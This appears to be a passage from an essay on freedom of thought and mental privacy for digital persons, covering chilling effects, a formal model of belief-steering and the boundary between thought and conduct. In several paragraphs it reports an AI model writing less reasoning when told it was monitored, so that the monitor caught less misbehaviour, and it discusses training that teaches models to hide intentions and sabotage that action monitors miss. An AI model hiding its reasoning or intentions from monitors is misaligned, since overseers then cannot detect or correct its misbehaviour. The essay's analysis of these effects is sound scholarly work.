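Supporters of freedom of thought say that people can't think freely if they know someone is reading their mind. McCarthy-Jones describes an experiment in which Eriksen and Kuethe gave people 15 words and asked what other words came to mind. They followed five of the answers with electric shocks. When they repeated the exercise without shocks, people gave the punished answers less often, and some didn't realise why. This suggests that people can learn to avoid a thought without deciding to. But participants said their answers aloud, so they may have changed only what they reported, and an electric shock is a much harsher consequence than having one's mind read.

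Marthews and Tucker studied a more realistic case, the period after Edward Snowden revealed in June 2013 how extensively governments were monitoring the internet. Searches for terms that might get someone into trouble with the government fell by about 10%. McCarthy-Jones counts internet searches as thought, so for him the drop is direct evidence of self-censorship. For anyone who considers a search an action, the drop shows only that people became more careful about what they did.

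There is now some evidence from AI models as well. In one test, OpenAI told Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning, but did not ask it to hide anything. OpenAI reports that Astra wrote much less reasoning and that the monitor caught less of its misbehaviour. In another test, the same kind of warning made little difference. It is unclear whether Astra reasoned less or only wrote less down. If digital persons reacted like this, reading their text would miss plotters who could think silently and impair the thinking of innocent people who needed to write.

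Davies and Bearman warn that penalising particular content in a model's chain of thought during training can teach the model to hide bad intentions instead of giving them up. An authority that punished digital persons for thoughts it read in their minds might also teach them to hide bad intentions. So even a government that cared only about safety would have a reason to respect the ban on punishing thoughts.

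A court applying Article 17 can count the effect on thinking among the harms of an inspection, but it will probably underestimate that harm. Nobody can show a judge the novel or political idea that a digital person decided not to think about, whereas a false flag leaves a record and somebody who can complain about it.

### From reading to steering

Someone who knows what a person believes also knows which new belief would change their mind. Pasetto, Benzmüller and Markovich (2026), in *Formalizing Mental Privacy in LogiKEy*, show with a formal model how someone could use this knowledge to get around freedom of thought. In the model, each right is a duty that other people owe to the right-holder.

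In a slightly simplified notation, B(a, φ) means that a believes the statement φ, and K(b, φ) means that b knows φ. E(b, φ) means that b brings it about that φ is true. The symbol ¬ means "not" and ◇ means "it is possible that". O(b→a, φ) means that b owes a a duty to ensure φ. For a protected belief φ, freedom of thought gives every other agent b this duty:

O(b→a, ¬E(b, ¬◇B(a, φ)))

In the model, b must not make any of three attitudes impossible for a: believing φ, disbelieving it, or suspending judgement about it. Ordinary persuasion is allowed because it leaves all three possible.

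The duty for mental privacy is longer, because it concerns one agent's knowledge of another's beliefs:

O(c→a, E(c, ◇E(a, ¬◇K(b, B(a, φ)))))

Under this formulation, the duty-bearer, which might be a company, must ensure that a digital mind can prevent anyone else, including the company itself, from knowing that it holds a particular belief. The duty doesn't require secrecy, since the mind may choose to let others know.

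Pasetto and colleagues apply both duties to Alice, who uses Cerebra, an immersive platform that infers her beliefs from brain signals and machine-learning predictions. Alice believes that this year is warmer than last year. She also believes that if it is, and last year was too cold, then climate change is acceptable. She hasn't decided whether last year was too cold or whether climate change is acceptable. Freedom of thought protects her view on whether climate change is acceptable, but not her view of last year's weather.

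Once Cerebra knows Alice's beliefs, it steers her into believing that last year was too cold. Alice then concludes for herself that climate change is acceptable. Cerebra has changed her protected belief without forcing the change on her, so a program that looked only for direct coercion of protected beliefs would find no breach.

Pasetto and colleagues checked the story with Isabelle/HOL, software for verifying proofs, and found that its assumptions can all be true together. They also derived a violation of mental privacy, since Alice can't stop Cerebra from knowing what she believes. In the model, a platform can therefore obey the duty not to coerce a protected belief and still cause that belief to change.

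The Cerebra example doesn't prove that reading leads to steering. Pasetto and colleagues assume that if Cerebra knows Alice's two beliefs, it prevents her from disbelieving or suspending judgement on the claim about last year. They also assume that Cerebra keeps its duty about the protected belief. The second assumption is reasonable, because Alice could still reject the conclusion by giving up one of her earlier beliefs. The first gives Cerebra much more control over Alice than any advertiser has over a human. It's more realistic for a digital mind, because engineers with access to its activations may be able to alter them as well as read them.

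Whether the model has a gap depends on how much freedom of thought protects. Bublitz thinks it covers any mental content, in which case Cerebra violates it by blocking Alice's doubts about last year's weather. There is no violation if, as Ligthart thinks, it mainly covers weighty convictions, because beliefs about the weather are too trivial to count. The example is therefore a good argument against combining a narrow definition of thought with a test applied to one belief at a time.

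The Cerebra case is less clearly an argument against the privacy framing, since mental privacy is the duty that Cerebra breaks. But the model's version of that duty has none of the many exceptions that apply to the legal right to privacy. An authority with a lawful reason to read Alice's mind might comply with Article 17 and still learn exactly how to change her views. A statute that permits mind reading should therefore forbid the authority to use what it learns to influence anyone, and should deny officials who can read minds access to any system that can edit them.

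### Thought that operates tools

McCarthy-Jones sets out the classic argument that the state may never punish thoughts, because it may punish only what violates other people's important interests, and thoughts can't do that. The argument would also help explain why thoughts should be free from inspection, since a state has less reason to look for something harmless.

If creating a risk counts as harm, McCarthy-Jones doubts that thoughts are harmless. States punish reckless driving even when nobody gets hurt, and the legal scholar Gabriel Mendlow argues that a carefully considered intention to kill can be just as dangerous. Mendlow still opposes punishing it, because he thinks punishing thoughts is an indirect way of controlling minds. Another argument against punishing intentions is that people can change their minds before they act. If the state punished the decision itself, someone who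 had already made it would have less reason to stop.

American law can give people a lot of time to abandon a planned crime before they are guilty of attempting it. McCarthy-Jones describes a case in which police found a man in disguise in a van 200 feet from a bank. He told them he had been five minutes from robbing it, but this wasn't enough to convict him of attempted robbery.

A digital person may have almost no interval between thought and action. Suppose it runs a water treatment plant through a direct connection, so that a certain pattern in its activations opens a valve. Deciding to open the valve and opening it could then be a single event that is both a thought and an act.

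If a digital person sends a signal that opens a valve, the law should treat the signal as conduct, just as it treats a human pressing a switch. The digital person's reasons, doubts and rejected alternatives remain thoughts. A workable test is whether the person deliberately sent a signal that changed something outside its mind. If it imagines opening the valve and decides not to, it has not acted. If a badly designed connection opens the valve whenever the person thinks about water, that is an accident, and the engineers should fix the connection.

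A broader rule that treated all thinking by a mind connected to tools as conduct would leave most digital persons with hardly any freedom of thought. It would do the same to a paralysed human who moves a cursor through a brain implant.

OpenAI already makes a similar distinction when it compares monitors that see only a model's reasoning, only its actions, or both. It finds that actions alone are often enough to reveal highly destructive behaviour, but are much less useful for detecting subtle misbehaviour, such as deliberately poor work, which looks like an honest failure. An authority that watched only the valve would notice a flood but might miss a digital engineer deliberately neglecting repairs.

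The state can also delay access to tools, which doesn't require anyone to read a digital person's thoughts. If a digital person thinks 1,000 times faster than a human, holding every order for DNA for one day would give it what feels like almost three years to change its mind, and would give the supplier a day to check the order. This works well for things that already take days to deliver, but badly for cyberattacks, because delaying every message would make the internet useless to innocent digital persons.

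A digital person might be able to harm somebody by thought alone. If they could imagine another mind in such detail that it became conscious, torturing it in imagination would have a real victim. Nobody knows whether this is possible. If it is, the law could treat the torture as conduct towards another person, even though it happened entirely inside the digital person's mind and only an inspection would reveal it.

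For the more ordinary dangers, controlling tools is a serious alternative to reading minds. A government that relies on the privacy framing should have to show why such controls aren't enough. The state could require a licence to operate a water plant or order DNA, and check what licensed persons do. This would inconvenience many innocent digital persons but leave them free to think whatever they liked.
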